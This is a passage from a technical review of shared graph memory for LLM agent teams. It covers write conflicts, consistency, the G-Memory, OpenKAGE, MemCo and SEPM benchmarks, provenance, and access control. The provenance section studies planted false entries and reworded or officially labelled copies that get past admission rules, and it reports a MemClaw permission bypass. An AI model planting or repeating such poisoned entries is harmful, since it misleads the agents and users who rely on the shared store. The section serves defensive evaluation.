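The best interval for merging depends on what the team merges. Wu, Luo and colleagues had a model condense each agent's past tasks into general procedures. Doing this after every five tasks scored 49.4, while intervals of two, ten and twenty scored 45.1, 46.9 and 47.3. They suggest that two tasks give too little evidence for a general lesson, while longer intervals delay its use. A change of ledger can be shared without gathering evidence from several tasks. If the payments team merged its graphs only at midnight, an agent tracing a refund test that failed on the afternoon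 of 10 March would still arrive at Onyx. The team could send facts directly to the common graph and merge only the lessons overnight.

### A write that rests on an old read

On 9 March the Researcher starts a long review of supplier contracts. It searches the graph, which shows that the payments service depends on ledger-v1. At 10:00 on 10 March the Coder records the move to ledger-v2. At noon the Researcher finishes and writes (payments-service, depends_on, ledger-v1).

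The Researcher reasoned correctly from what it had read. As Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, explain, a value that an agent reads stays in its context unchanged, and the agent treats it as true until it reads again or receives a notice. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, calls the result stale generation. An agent reads a record at time r and writes at time w. In between, at time u, another agent gives the record a different value:

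r < u < w

The gap between reading and writing is short in an ordinary database transaction, but an agent may spend minutes or hours generating text in between. Stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions in Khan's three test workloads. Khan designed the first and last workloads to produce very low and very high rates, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in practice.

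What the Tester finds that afternoon depends on the rule for conflicting writes:

| Rule | Ledger edges after noon | Supplier found |
|---|---|---|
| Last write wins | ledger-v1 | Onyx |
| Version check | ledger-v2, after the Researcher reads again | Basalt |
| Append-only, with timestamps | Both | Onyx or Basalt, depending on which date the search uses |

Under **last write wins**, the Researcher's later entry replaces the Coder's, and neither agent receives an error. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents, reports that this rule preserved only 10 of every 40 contributions when four agents worked on the same records.

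**Version checks.** The store numbers each version of a record. The Researcher read version 1, so its write applies only if version 1 is still current. The Coder has since created version 2, so the store rejects the write, and the Researcher must reread the record before retrying. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the same check with a hash, a short code computed from the stored text, instead of a version number.

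In a graph, this requires the software to treat the service's ledger as one record. If each edge is a separate record, the Researcher's edge is a new entry and passes the check. If the team replaced "depends_on" with a relation that allows only one value, such as "uses_ledger", the software could reject the second edge.

**Append-only edges.** Nothing is lost, but sorting by recording date picks the wrong edge, because the outdated claim is the newer entry. Sorting by the date when each fact became true works if the Researcher's edge carries the original start date, 15 January. It fails if the Researcher wrote "currently depends on" and the software took 10 March as the start. The most useful date here would be when each agent last checked its claim, since the Researcher checked on 9 March, before the Coder's update.

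### Weighing the evidence

Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, replace these rules with a score computed without a language model:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

Recency starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours. The evidence value is 0.85 for a tool's output, 0.75 for a document and 0.30 for an agent's unsupported claim, if the source is fully relevant. Trust starts at 0.5 and reflects how often the agent has been right in that field. If two claims' scores differ by less than 0.05, the software keeps both, and the existing one stays active.

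Suppose the Coder's claim cites the output of a deployment tool and the Researcher's cites a contract. At noon the Coder's claim is two hours old and scores (0.944 + 0.85 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.765. The Researcher's scores (1 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.75. The software keeps both, and the Tester still finds Basalt. But if the Researcher finishes at 10:00 the next day, the Coder's score has fallen to 0.617, and the Researcher's outdated claim replaces the Coder's correct one. The same would happen with any delay of more than about ten hours. The score therefore needs either a slower decay for facts that rarely change or a recency term based on when the agent last checked.

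On a question-answering test, the score selected a wrong answer over an available correct one in 3.9% of the conflicts it decided, compared with 12.2% for last-write-wins. The rate was lower partly because the score decided only 21% of cases, while last-write-wins decided 89%. Repeating the same writes in sequence always gave the same result, but when agents submitted them at the same time, the active claim varied between runs.

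*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims by evidence before recency. In the version for software projects, a claim backed by a code change outranks a human note, and dates matter only if the evidence is equally strong. The Coder's claim would therefore win even if the Researcher wrote later. The losing claim stays in the store, marked "contested". The weakness is that if the team later announced another move only in a note, the older code-backed claim would outrank it.

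### When an update reaches the other agents

In computers whose processors share one memory, a consistency model specifies when one processor's writes become visible to the others, and in what order. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need such models too, and divides the problem into two parts. The first is when an agent's write becomes visible and how the system orders simultaneous writes. The second is how an agent should reconcile conflicting or outdated entries when it reads them.

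They consider both harder for agents than for processors. Agent memories mix evidence, plans and records of tool use, and agents rarely declare which entries their work depends on. Two entries may also conflict in meaning, or conflict only because of the state of the outside world. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally defined consistency for such systems. Khan's paper and the CoAgent paper both gave formal definitions in June.

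New facts can become visible in the shared store quickly. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) measured MemClaw, a commercial memory service. In its strictest mode, a write took a median of 1.8 seconds, and a search could find the new fact about 0.8 seconds later, roughly the time one search takes. A separate process marked contradicted facts as outdated within about six seconds, so both versions could briefly appear current. The Researcher's delay was much longer, because its copy of the old fact was in its context window. Yu and colleagues compare this short-term context to a processor's cache, which can hold an old value after main memory has changed.

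Databases handle outdated reads either by locking records or by restarting the transaction. With locks, the Coder could not record the move until the Researcher had finished its review. With restarts, the Researcher would have to redo its whole review because of one line. Lyu and colleagues instead have the software notify an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then judges whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work.

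The test used ten pairs of office and server-management tasks chosen to conflict. When two agents worked at once without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locks fixed most errors but made the work just 4% faster than running one agent after the other. Restarts were slower than that and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Notifications made the work 1.4 times as fast with 1.15 times the tokens, but about 5% of runs failed because an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered.

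Restarts use fewer tokens than locks when conflicts are rare. In Khan's tests, checking whether data had changed since an agent read it added about 8% to token use on one workload and nothing measurable on the others, while locks used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with one model and 2.3 times with another.

Notices can also cause an endless loop, in which each agent's correction prompts the other to revise its work. CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents before they start and notifying only those later in the order. If the Researcher ranks before the Coder, the software treats the Researcher's write as the earlier one even though it arrived later, and ledger-v2 stays current. Notices reach only open sessions, so a plan that the Researcher saved before its session ended needs recorded links to the facts behind it, such as Kumiho's Depends_On edges.

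### Conflicts that no single record shows

Databases can reliably stop two writers from silently overwriting the same record. They can also check whether anything a transaction read has since changed, not only the records it writes. That matters if the Researcher doesn't edit the ledger edge but creates a new entry, "Report failed refunds to Onyx". A version check on the new entry passes because no other agent has touched it, even though the fact it relies on has changed.

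S-Bus catches such cases by logging the records each agent requests and rejecting a write if any of them has since changed. But much of what an agent uses is already in its context from earlier steps. In one test, the requests within a single step covered only 26% of the records the agents referred to. A log kept for the whole session covered far more, though Khan estimates that its true coverage is below 70%.

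Two entries can also conflict even when neither agent read anything that later changed. Suppose the Coder records the move to ledger-v2 while the Researcher, working only from a contract, writes (Onyx, handles_refunds_for, payments-service). The two triples share no subject, relation or object. Only a reader who knows that Onyx's contract covered just ledger-v1 would see the conflict. A database can enforce a rule about this if someone has written one, but it can't infer the rule from the entries.

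The opposite mistake is to treat a contradiction as a repetition. MemClaw's near-duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 test writes, some of them because "X is A" and "X is B" are almost the same text. Margalit and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the rejections were real contradictions, because their test texts were also repetitive. MemClaw resolved all 90 contradictions in which both sides got past the filter. A filter like this could discard the Coder's update as a repeat of the sentence about ledger-v1.

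Preserving every write doesn't resolve contradictions between them. When several agents wrote to one shared text, 100% of the results contradicted themselves with S-Bus's checks on, compared with 85.6% with them off. The rate was lower without the checks because agents overwrote some of the conflicting passages. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus only where each agent writes to its own record and reads the others'.

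LatticeMind uses rules for conflicts that a program can detect, such as two rollouts booked for the same time, and calls a language model only for conflicts of meaning. On 75 questions with contradictory sources, it answered 97% correctly, compared with 61% for the best method that combined the agents' answers without a shared memory. Removing either the rules or the model lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points. In this test, however, the conflicting statements arrived together. In the payments graph, the software would first have to pick out the related entries about Onyx and ledger-v2 from among thousands.

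## Four graph memories built for agent teams, and their test results

Agents are less likely to contradict each other over lessons than over facts. The Coder and the Researcher may disagree about which ledger the payments service uses today, but both would probably accept the advice to rerun the refund test after any change of ledger. Four graph memories built for teams, G-Memory, OpenKAGE, MemCo and SEPM, mostly share lessons, in forms such as conversations from past tasks, general rules, procedures and program code. Their tests mainly measure how well a team completes tasks, not whether an agent can trace the supplier behind a failed test. An earlier system, DAMCS (2025), gave each agent its own graph and had agents send structured messages to chosen partners, but according to *OpenKAGE* the system had no shared store.

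### G-Memory: records of how a team worked

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *G-Memory*, store a team's past work in three linked graphs.

- **The interaction graph** holds the conversation from one task. Each node is a message with its sender, and an edge runs from a message to a later one that it prompted.
- **The query graph** has one node per past task, with the task's text, whether the team succeeded, and the task's interaction graph. An edge means that one task's record was useful for another.
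- **The insight graph** holds general lessons. Each lesson has a list of the tasks it is tied to, and edges connect it to related lessons.

Suppose the payments team finds out why a refund test failed. The query graph gains a node for that task, marked as resolved, and the interaction graph keeps the three agents' messages. The insight graph might gain the lesson "Check which ledger is current before contacting a supplier."

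When a new task arrives, the software searches in five steps:

1. It embeds the task's text and finds the k most similar past tasks, with k set to 1 or 2.
2. It adds every task one edge away from these, in either direction.
3. It goes up to the insight graph and collects each lesson whose list includes any of these tasks.
4. It goes down to the interaction graphs. A language model rates how useful each past task is, keeps the best two to five, and cuts their conversations to the steps that mattered.
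5. A language model adapts the lessons and excerpts to each agent's role, so the Tester and the Researcher start with different advice.

In one example, a team has to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The search returns an earlier task, putting a clean egg in a microwave, in which one agent tried to store the egg before cleaning it and another intervened. Both tasks require cleaning the object before putting it in place.

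After the task, the software adds a node for it and links that node to the past tasks the model kept and to every task listed under the lessons the team used. A model may also write new lessons. The software then adds the new task to the list of each lesson the team used, even if the team failed, so a bad lesson becomes easier to retrieve with every failure it contributes to. The search does not use the edges between lessons.

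The tests covered five benchmarks, three models (GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen-2.5) and three frameworks for running a team of agents (AutoGen, DyLAN and MacNet). The table shows the published scores averaged over the nine combinations of model and framework. The last column compares G-Memory with the best of six other memories in each combination.

| Benchmark | Task | Gain over no memory, in points | Range of gains | Lead over best other memory |
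|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text world | 12.8 | 5.2 to 20.9 | 3.1 |
| ScienceWorld | Science experiments in a text world | 9.0 | 3.5 to 13.8 | 2.3 |
| PDDL | Strategy games | 7.1 | 4.0 to 12.2 | 3.0 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop questions | 5.5 | 3.0 to 10.1 | 2.1 |
| FEVER | Checking factual claims | 5.7 | 3.3 to 9.1 | 2.7 |

The paper's summary gives only G-Memory's largest gains, 20.89 percentage points on tasks in simulated environments and 10.12 on knowledge questions. The first comes from MacNet with the larger Qwen model on ALFWorld, where G-Memory raised the score from 58.2% to 79.1%. A simpler memory taken from Generative Agents, which stores observations and reflections on them, reached 73.1% in the same setting. The second comes from AutoGen with the same model on HotpotQA, where G-Memory raised the score from 24.5% to 34.6% and the simpler memory reached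 33.2%. The simpler memory therefore achieved most of both gains without G-Memory's graphs.

G-Memory beat every alternative in all 45 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. But several leads are tiny. On ALFWorld, which has 134 tasks, a 1.5-point lead amounts to two tasks. The tables give no error ranges.

The controls give little evidence of what the graphs contribute. Zhang and colleagues found that following edges for two or three hops often gave worse results than following them for one. With AutoGen on PDDL, for example, the score fell from 55.2 at one hop to 49.8 at two. They don't describe a version of G-Memory that follows no edges, which would have shown what the graph adds to plain similarity search. They also have no version in which each agent has a private memory. Some of the rival memories search each agent's own history, but they differ from G-Memory in many other ways.

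Zhang and colleagues tested G-Memory with only the lessons and with only the conversations. Leaving out the lessons lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points with AutoGen and 3.8 with DyLAN, while leaving out the conversations lowered them by 4.0 and 3.4. They conclude that the conversations matter slightly more, but scores fell further without the lessons. Four of the eight scores for the reduced versions also match, to two decimal places, scores the paper gives for the Generative Agents memory, so a copying error is possible.

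Later tests by other researchers had more mixed results. *MemCo* reports that, with the open model Qwen3-32B, G-Memory raised success on ALFWorld chores in unfamiliar rooms from 79.7% to 87.2% but lowered the PDDL score from 76.3% to 68.5%.

### OpenKAGE: one graph for three Minecraft players

In OpenKAGE, three agents play Minecraft in separate copies of the same world. They can't trade tools or help each other fight, so any benefit of being in a group has to come from sharing knowledge.

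At the end of each game day the world pauses, and a language model reads the agent's log and writes to its graph. One agent's private layer recorded that on day 14 it had irrigated its farm and the water had washed away a wheat crop. The shareable layer received the general lesson, which was to use a different command for pouring water and to dig a lower pit to stop flooding. The model also turns code that worked that day into skills, which the other agents can call the next morning. The text lessons wait until a second model merges them into the common graph, every two game days. This model has four instructions:

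- **Merge synonyms.** For each new concept, an embedding search suggests up to three existing ones that may mean the same. The model decides, and keeps the name already in use.
- **Record agreement.** If several agents reached a conclusion independently, the text of the entry says so. A claim from one agent still goes in, to await confirmation.
- **Resolve contradictions.** The model first asks whether both claims hold under different conditions, such as by day and by night. It corrects a claim only if it is simply wrong.
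- **Extend what exists.** New details go into the matching concept instead of a new one beside it.

Nothing checks whether the model follows these instructions, except for the limits on an entry's length and number of parts. After a merge, the software deletes the agents' own copies of the text lessons, and no entry links back to the log it came from, so the team has no originals to use to undo a wrong merge.

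The software searches the graphs whenever an agent sets or revises its plan. It takes the four concepts most similar to the goal and drops any whose similarity is below 80% of the best one's. From the rest it follows edges for up to two hops. An edge from concept u to neighbor v scores

score = z + log s

where z measures how well the relation's name fits the goal, compared with the other relations at u, and s is a count of how often searches have used v. The software then chooses edges at random, with weights proportional to

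eᶻ × s

On average it follows no more edges per hop than there are nodes to start from, which stops a hub from flooding the results.

The term z depends only on how a relation compares with the concept's other relations. If a concept has two relations, the usual formula for standardizing scores always gives +1 and −1, even if the two fit the goal almost equally well. The better one then gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the other. The term s can offset this. It starts at 1 for each concept, rises by 0.1 each time a search returns that concept, and never falls. After 64 returns, a neighbor reached through the worse relation has the same weight as a never-returned neighbor reached through the better one. This boost can reinforce itself, as Mem0's does.

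The main test ran for 30 game days, with ten groups of three agents for each version and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. The hardest goals were obsidian, which requires a diamond pickaxe and water poured over lava, and the Nether, a separate dimension that players enter through an obsidian portal. The table shows how many of each version's 30 agents reached each goal.

| Version | Deaths per agent | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether |
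|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| No sharing | 17.4 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Sharing without merging | 17.6 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat retrieval | 15.6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| No private layer | 11.6 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| No shareable layer | 14.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner only | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 73.6 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager | 228.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Voyager and Echo are earlier Minecraft agents that learn alone. The researchers rebuilt both on low-level commands, without Voyager's ready-made mining and crafting routines, so the low scores don't measure the original systems.

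The planner-only version uses the same model and commands as OpenKAGE but has no graphs, daily reflection or skills, so the difference in deaths (27.9 against OpenKAGE's 16.2) reflects the combined effect of all three. The "no sharing" version isolates the effect of sharing, because each agent keeps its own graph, reflection and skills and loses only access to the others'. It had nearly as few deaths as the full system and almost as many agents with diamond tools.

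That leaves obsidian, which six agents obtained with sharing and two without. Agents in a group share knowledge, so counting groups is fairer. Four of ten groups obtained obsidian with sharing, and two of ten did without it. If sharing made no difference, a split at least this favorable to sharing would still occur about 31% of the time.

By day 30, each agent could choose from about 132 skills, 44 of which it had written itself, and 62% of all skill calls were to skills written by another agent. Calls to teammates' skills failed with an error 5.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for an agent's own skills. But a call can run without an error and still achieve nothing, and sharing skills didn't give the agents a clear lead over agents that worked alone.

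Fewer agents reached diamond tools when they shared records without merging them (14) than when they shared nothing (21). The researchers suggest that when three agents add their records word for word, the same failure appears several times and crowds out the rule that would prevent it. The gap may also be partly due to chance, because results varied widely between groups with identical settings.

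Of these tests, flat retrieval comes closest to comparing a graph with a flat store. The software still finds the best-matching concepts but returns them as a list, without following edges. With flat retrieval, 12 agents reached diamond tools, half as many as with the full search. Some of the difference may come from the amount of text, because the full search returned about 24% more when an agent made its plan. Agents without the private layer died least often of all, but none obtained obsidian.

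Results with three other models were mixed. With GLM-5.3, ten of 30 OpenKAGE agents obtained obsidian, while none of the 120 planner-only agents did across all four models. But fewer OpenKAGE agents than planner-only agents had diamond tools with hy4-preview (13 versus 29) and Kimi-K3 (10 versus 15).

The researchers also gave the common graph and skills of one finished DeepSeek group to three new groups running on GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, and ran three more GLM groups that started with nothing. Agents given the knowledge died an average of 19.7 times, compared with 25.7 for the others. Seven of the nine found diamonds and one obtained obsidian, while only three of the others found diamonds and none obtained obsidian. This suggests that knowledge written by one model can help another. However, all the worlds used the same seed and so had the same terrain. The model that merges lessons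 is told to leave out coordinates, but the researchers didn't check whether it did, and any that remained would have led the new agents straight to useful places.

OpenKAGE made 21% more model calls per game night than the planner-only version and processed about 4.2 times as much text, mostly for reflection and merging. A complete run took 12.1 hours instead of 7.6.

### MemCo: a lesson needs votes before agents share it

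OpenKAGE accepts a lesson from a single agent, and other agents may confirm it later, whereas MemCo accepts a lesson only after repeated success.

The software builds each agent's private graph from its episodes (its attempts at tasks), joining them wherever two nodes have the same type and normalized text. It extracts the records for sharing directly from the episodes.

To prepare a record for sharing, the software replaces particular objects with roles and removes places. A kettle's current position stays private, but "fill the object, then heat it" can go to the team. The software merges records from different agents only if their type, conditions, actions and outcome match exactly. "Clean the cloth and put it on the countertop" and "clean the soap and put it on the vanity" become one workflow. Filling something at a tap and cleaning it there remain separate workflows, although both need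 water. Exact matching avoids the false merges that matching by similarity can cause, but it also keeps two agents' lessons separate if they differ in any of these parts.

Each episode then gives a record at most one vote, for or against. Let s be the number of votes and ρ the share in favor. The software doesn't use ρ directly, because one success in one attempt would give a perfect 100%. It uses the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of the true success rate:

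W = (sρ + z²/2 − z √(sρ(1 − ρ) + z²/4)) / (s + z²)

MemCo sets z to about 1.645, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and shares a record if W is at least 0.35. The rule works out as follows:

| Votes for | Votes against | W | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0.43 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | Yes |
| 14 | 14 | 0.35 | Yes |

The rule filters out lucky one-time successes, but with enough votes it also lets in a procedure that fails half the time. The software removes a record from the common store when new votes push it below the threshold.

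That shared store is a plain collection of records, so only the agents' private memories in MemCo are graphs. At every step an agent receives up to five entries from its own memory and five from the shared store. The software picks the entries that best fit the current situation, the stage of the task and the goal, and discards any whose conditions don't hold.

Each agent first gathered experience in its own area, such as one of four sets of ALFWorld tasks. The researchers then froze the memories and tested every agent on new tasks from all the areas. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed or answered correctly, averaged over three runs. The baseline agents had a prompt but no lasting memory.

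| Model | Memory | FEVER | PDDL | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 56.8 | 44.4 | 60.3 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | G-Memory | 55.5 | 39.4 | 62.2 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | MemCo | 60.2 | 53.0 | 84.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 63.0 | 57.8 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | G-Memory | 63.0 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | MemCo | 70.9 | 55.6 | 40.3 | 50.0 |
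| Qwen3-32B | None | 66.7 | 76.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | G-Memory | 68.6 | 68.5 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | MemCo | 71.2 | 78.9 | 96.6 | 97.5 |

MemCo beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The gains were largest on ALFWorld with the small Qwen model, and smaller on PDDL, where GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with MemCo than without it. On ScienceWorld, which the researchers tested only with Qwen3-32B, MemCo raised the success rate from 13.8% to 30.5%, while G-Memory reached 21.7%.

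Of the four systems, MemCo also has the clearest test of sharing. Using Qwen3-32B, the researchers froze one set of memories and varied which of them the agents could read. In new rooms, agents completed 89.6% of tasks with only their own memory, 97.1% with only the shared memory, and 97.9% with both. Private memory seems to add about ten points to the baseline, and shared memory about eight more. In familiar rooms, agents completed 96.1% of tasks with only the shared memory and 97.4% with both.

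The common memory helped partly because it drew on experience from all four areas, while an agent with only its own memory had learned from one. Sharing is meant to pool experience, but a single agent that had worked through all four areas might have done as well. The researchers also made this comparison on only one set of memories, so the small differences between the common memory and the combination may be noise.

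Replacing W with the plain success rate ρ increased the common store from 426 records to 736 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points in familiar rooms and 1.4 in new ones. Giving the agent a fixed five entries from each store, instead of choosing and arranging them to suit the moment, lowered accuracy by 10.7 and 16.1 points respectively. None of the main ablations (tests with a part removed) takes away the private graph, so the results support sharing well-chosen records but don't show whether a graph helps to produce them.

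### SEPM: procedures with their prerequisites

One agent can follow a procedure as a list of steps, but a team also needs to know which steps depend on someone else's work. *SEPM* (Self-Evolving Procedural Memory; Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores these dependencies in a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges are prerequisites. The payments team's procedure for changing ledgers might run from "move the service" (Coder) to "run the refund test" (Tester) to "update the supplier record" (Researcher).

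For a new task, the software filters out stored procedures whose conditions don't fit and ranks the rest by keywords and similarity. A manager agent receives up to five procedures and uses them to draw up a task graph that assigns each step to an agent. The agents report actions, results and errors to a shared blackboard, with each report linked to one step. A step becomes ready only when the blackboard contains evidence that its prerequisites are complete.

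While the agents work, the software looks for signs that one has drifted from its assigned goal, that two agents report conflicting facts, or that an agent's own plan differs from the assigned one. For plans, it calculates

D = (steps that differ + prerequisites found in only one plan) / (all steps + all prerequisites)

The manager steps in if D is greater than 0.40. Suppose the Tester's plan leaves out the Coder's move to the new ledger. One step differs, one prerequisite is missing, and the two plans together contain three steps and two prerequisites, so

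D = (1 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.40

This falls just short of triggering a correction. The Tester would still have to wait because the blackboard has no evidence of the move, but short plans evidently need the second safeguard.

After the task, the software keeps the steps that evidence confirms. It records one step as a prerequisite for the next only if it made the next step possible, not merely because it came first. The result is a candidate procedure. It joins the pool once it passes safety and evidence checks and does at least as well in trials as the existing procedure after its cost is subtracted. By default one trial is enough, whereas MemCo requires two successes. The software attaches repeated failures to the procedure as warnings.

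Liu and colleagues tested SEPM on ALFWorld, on WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) and on OfficeBench (work with documents, spreadsheets, email and calendars). They used GPT-5 mini and ran each version once. SEPM scored highest on all three benchmarks with both AutoGen and DyLAN. With AutoGen, G-Memory scored 83.6%, 30.3% and 50.0%, well above the version without memory, so its advantage on ALFWorld appeared again in a second independent test. The next table shows how SEPM's parts affect its scores with AutoGen.

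| Version | ALFWorld | WebArena | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 59.7% | 12.4% | 41.7% |
| Blackboard only | 69.4% | 27.7% | 45.0% |
| Blackboard and stored procedures | 86.6% | 34.0% | 45.3% |
| Blackboard and corrections | 82.1% | 34.5% | 51.0% |
| All of SEPM | 89.6% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| All of SEPM, with text instead of graphs | 72.4% | 30.2% | 42.3% |

The blackboard and the corrections operate within a single task, and only the stored procedures carry over to the next one. SEPM gained 29.9 points on ALFWorld, but it gained 22.4 without the stored procedures. Adding them contributed the other 7.5 points, as well as 3.8 on WebArena and 3.7 on OfficeBench. If the procedures are added before the corrections, their contribution on ALFWorld rises to 17.2 points, because the two partly prevent the same mistakes. In either order, much of the total gain comes from better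 coordination rather than memory.

In the last row, the procedures' prerequisites are written as sentences, so the software has no graph to work with. The score falls by 17.2, 8.1 and 12.3 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the explicit graph, which lets a program find every step that a change affects. That is plausible for SEPM as a whole, but the experiment can't show that a graph makes a better memory, because the text version also lost the task graph that the agents used for coordination. The text version scored below the version with no stored procedures on all three benchmarks, so the drop is larger than the gain from the procedures. At least part of the loss must come from weaker coordination or from text procedures that misled the agents.

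SEPM used 5.2 million tokens on ALFWorld, compared with 4.4 million without added memory and 5.7 million with G-Memory. Liu and colleagues did not test a version in which each agent kept its procedures private.

### Which comparisons the tests make

A test can support three separate claims: that memory helps, that sharing it helps, and that storing or searching it as a graph helps. Each claim needs a control that differs only in the feature being tested.

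| System | Memory against no memory | Shared against private | Graph against flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory | Yes. Average gains of 5.5 to 12.8 points, depending on the benchmark | No. The private memories it competed with had different designs | No. The tests vary the number of hops but don't remove the edges |
| OpenKAGE | Not alone. The control also lacks reflection and skills | Yes, but inconclusive. Four of ten groups obtained obsidian with sharing, two of ten without | Partly. 24 agents reached diamond tools with graph search and 12 with a flat list, which also contained less text |
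| MemCo | Yes. Better in 11 of 12 cases | Yes. 97.9% with both memories and 89.6% with private memory only, in new rooms, from one set of memories | No. The private graph is present in all the main tests, and the common store is flat |
| SEPM | Yes. Stored procedures add 3.7 to 7.5 points to the rest of the system, in one run each | No | Partly. Text costs 8.1 to 17.2 points, but the change also removes the graph used for coordination |

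## Provenance, permissions and the spread of errors

Tests of team memories mostly measure what agents gain from one another's work, but a shared store also passes on mistakes. If the Researcher saves the wrong supplier in a private notes file, the error misleads only the Researcher. If the error is in the team's graph, the Tester may act on it and the Coder may build a summary on it. Each may then write it back in its own words. Someone can also plant a false entry, which spreads in the same way.

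### One source, two witnesses

Suppose the Researcher reads an old contract on 12 March and writes that Onyx maintains the payments ledger. The next day the Coder copies Onyx from this entry into an overview of the service without checking who maintains the ledger. When the refund test fails, the Tester's search returns both entries, along with one that names Basalt. Both Onyx entries come from the same contract, but they look like agreement between two colleagues with different jobs.

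An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from. If each entry links to whatever its author used, a program can trace two entries back to the same contract and count them as one source. Without such links, it can only compare their wording.

Li and colleagues tested Mem0's duplicate merging with teams of six agents and also compared several rules for admitting claims to the shared store. Over six rounds, the agents read their assigned documents and the store, and proposed claims to add to it. A final agent then answered a question from the store alone. In some runs, one agent received a false document and a copy of it. The table shows how often the final answer repeated the falsehood.

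| Rule for admitting a claim | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy labelled as an official record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| A cited source supports it and none contradicts it | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| A language model approves it | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Two sources support it, not counting similar texts twice | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| An authoritative type of source supports it | 0% | 0% | 70% |
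| Two sources support it, with all copying known | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing texts stopped the word-for-word copy but not the reworded one. Checking the type of source stopped both, but failed when the copy had an official label. The last rule stopped all three, but it used the researchers' own list of which document copied which, and no real system has such a list. The rule also can't establish whether a claim is true. When a second, independent document repeated the falsehood, the rule accepted the claim in 95% of runs. The payments team would have this problem if two separate old contracts both named Onyx.

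Requiring two sources also keeps out true claims that have only one. Across all the runs, the rule that discounted similar texts admitted 12% to 31% of false claims, depending on the model, and only 5% to 13% of true ones. That rule might well have rejected the Coder's report of the move to ledger-v2, since only the Coder had seen the move. The source-type rule gave the best balance, with 58% to 65% of final answers correct and 6% to 9% false.

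A false entry does the most damage when nothing in the store contradicts it. With no other source, the final agent repeated the false entry in 97% to 99% of cases. When the store held one true and one false entry, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, and 29% gave both. The team should therefore keep the Basalt entry visible even while it is unsure which supplier is right.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when agents read the store and write back what they find. With Claude Opus 5 and a store that admitted everything, agents proposed 8.3 claims per run if they could read the store and 2.2 if they couldn't, but the number of false entries was nearly the same, at 28 and 27 over 60 runs. Reading the store therefore produced a lot of apparent agreement but almost no new false entries. They didn't test whether that agreement would mislead a rule that counts supporters, as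 it might mislead the Tester.

### Permissions that follow the information

Provenance also matters for privacy, because a summary of a confidential contract can reveal what the contract says. Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, keep permissions in two graphs that can change over time. One links each user to the agents that user may call on, and the other links each agent to the resources it may open. Every stored entry has a permanent record of the agents that produced it and the resources they used. An agent a working for user u at time t may read entry m only if

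A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

Here A(m) is the set of agents that produced the entry, and A(u, t) is the set the user may call on. R(m) is the set of resources behind the entry, and R(a, t) is the set the agent may open. The rule uses current permissions, so if a user loses access to the Researcher, the Researcher's old entries disappear from that user's searches.

Suppose the payments team's manager may call on all three agents, but only the Researcher may open the contract archive. The entry recording that Basalt maintains ledger-v2 came from the archive, so the Tester can't read it, and the Tester's search stops at ledger-v2. The entry inherits the document's restriction even if the supplier's name isn't secret. Collaborative Memory can have a model remove sensitive details before an entry enters the shared store. But by the rule above, the cleaned entry would still list the archive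 as a resource, so the Tester couldn't read it.

In a simulation with five users, six specialist agents and 609 news articles, sharing memory reduced calls to the article collections by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Accuracy averaged above 90%. In another simulation, Rezazadeh and colleagues granted and withdrew permissions over time, and users reached only the agents and resources they had permission to use. They caution that a language model may still occasionally breach a policy.

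A correct rule also has to apply to every way of reaching an entry. Margalit and colleagues tested their own service, MemClaw, and found that when an agent requested an entry by its identifier, the software checked only whether the entry belonged to the same customer. An agent could therefore open another team's entry without the necessary rights. The developers fixed this the next day, and all 36 unauthorized attempts in a repeat test failed. Search had a filter for teams, but 72 of 164 searches that should have found nothing still returned the restricted entry. A graph adds another route, because a search can reach an entry through its neighbors. The software must check every node it reaches, not only the seeds where the search starts.

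MemClaw's provenance records worked better. Margalit and colleagues stored 50 chains of four entries, with each entry derived from the one before, and traced every chain back to its start. All 50 were complete, with the right authors recorded, and each step took about 0.3 seconds.

### MAP-Graph: ancestry, trust and a check before acting

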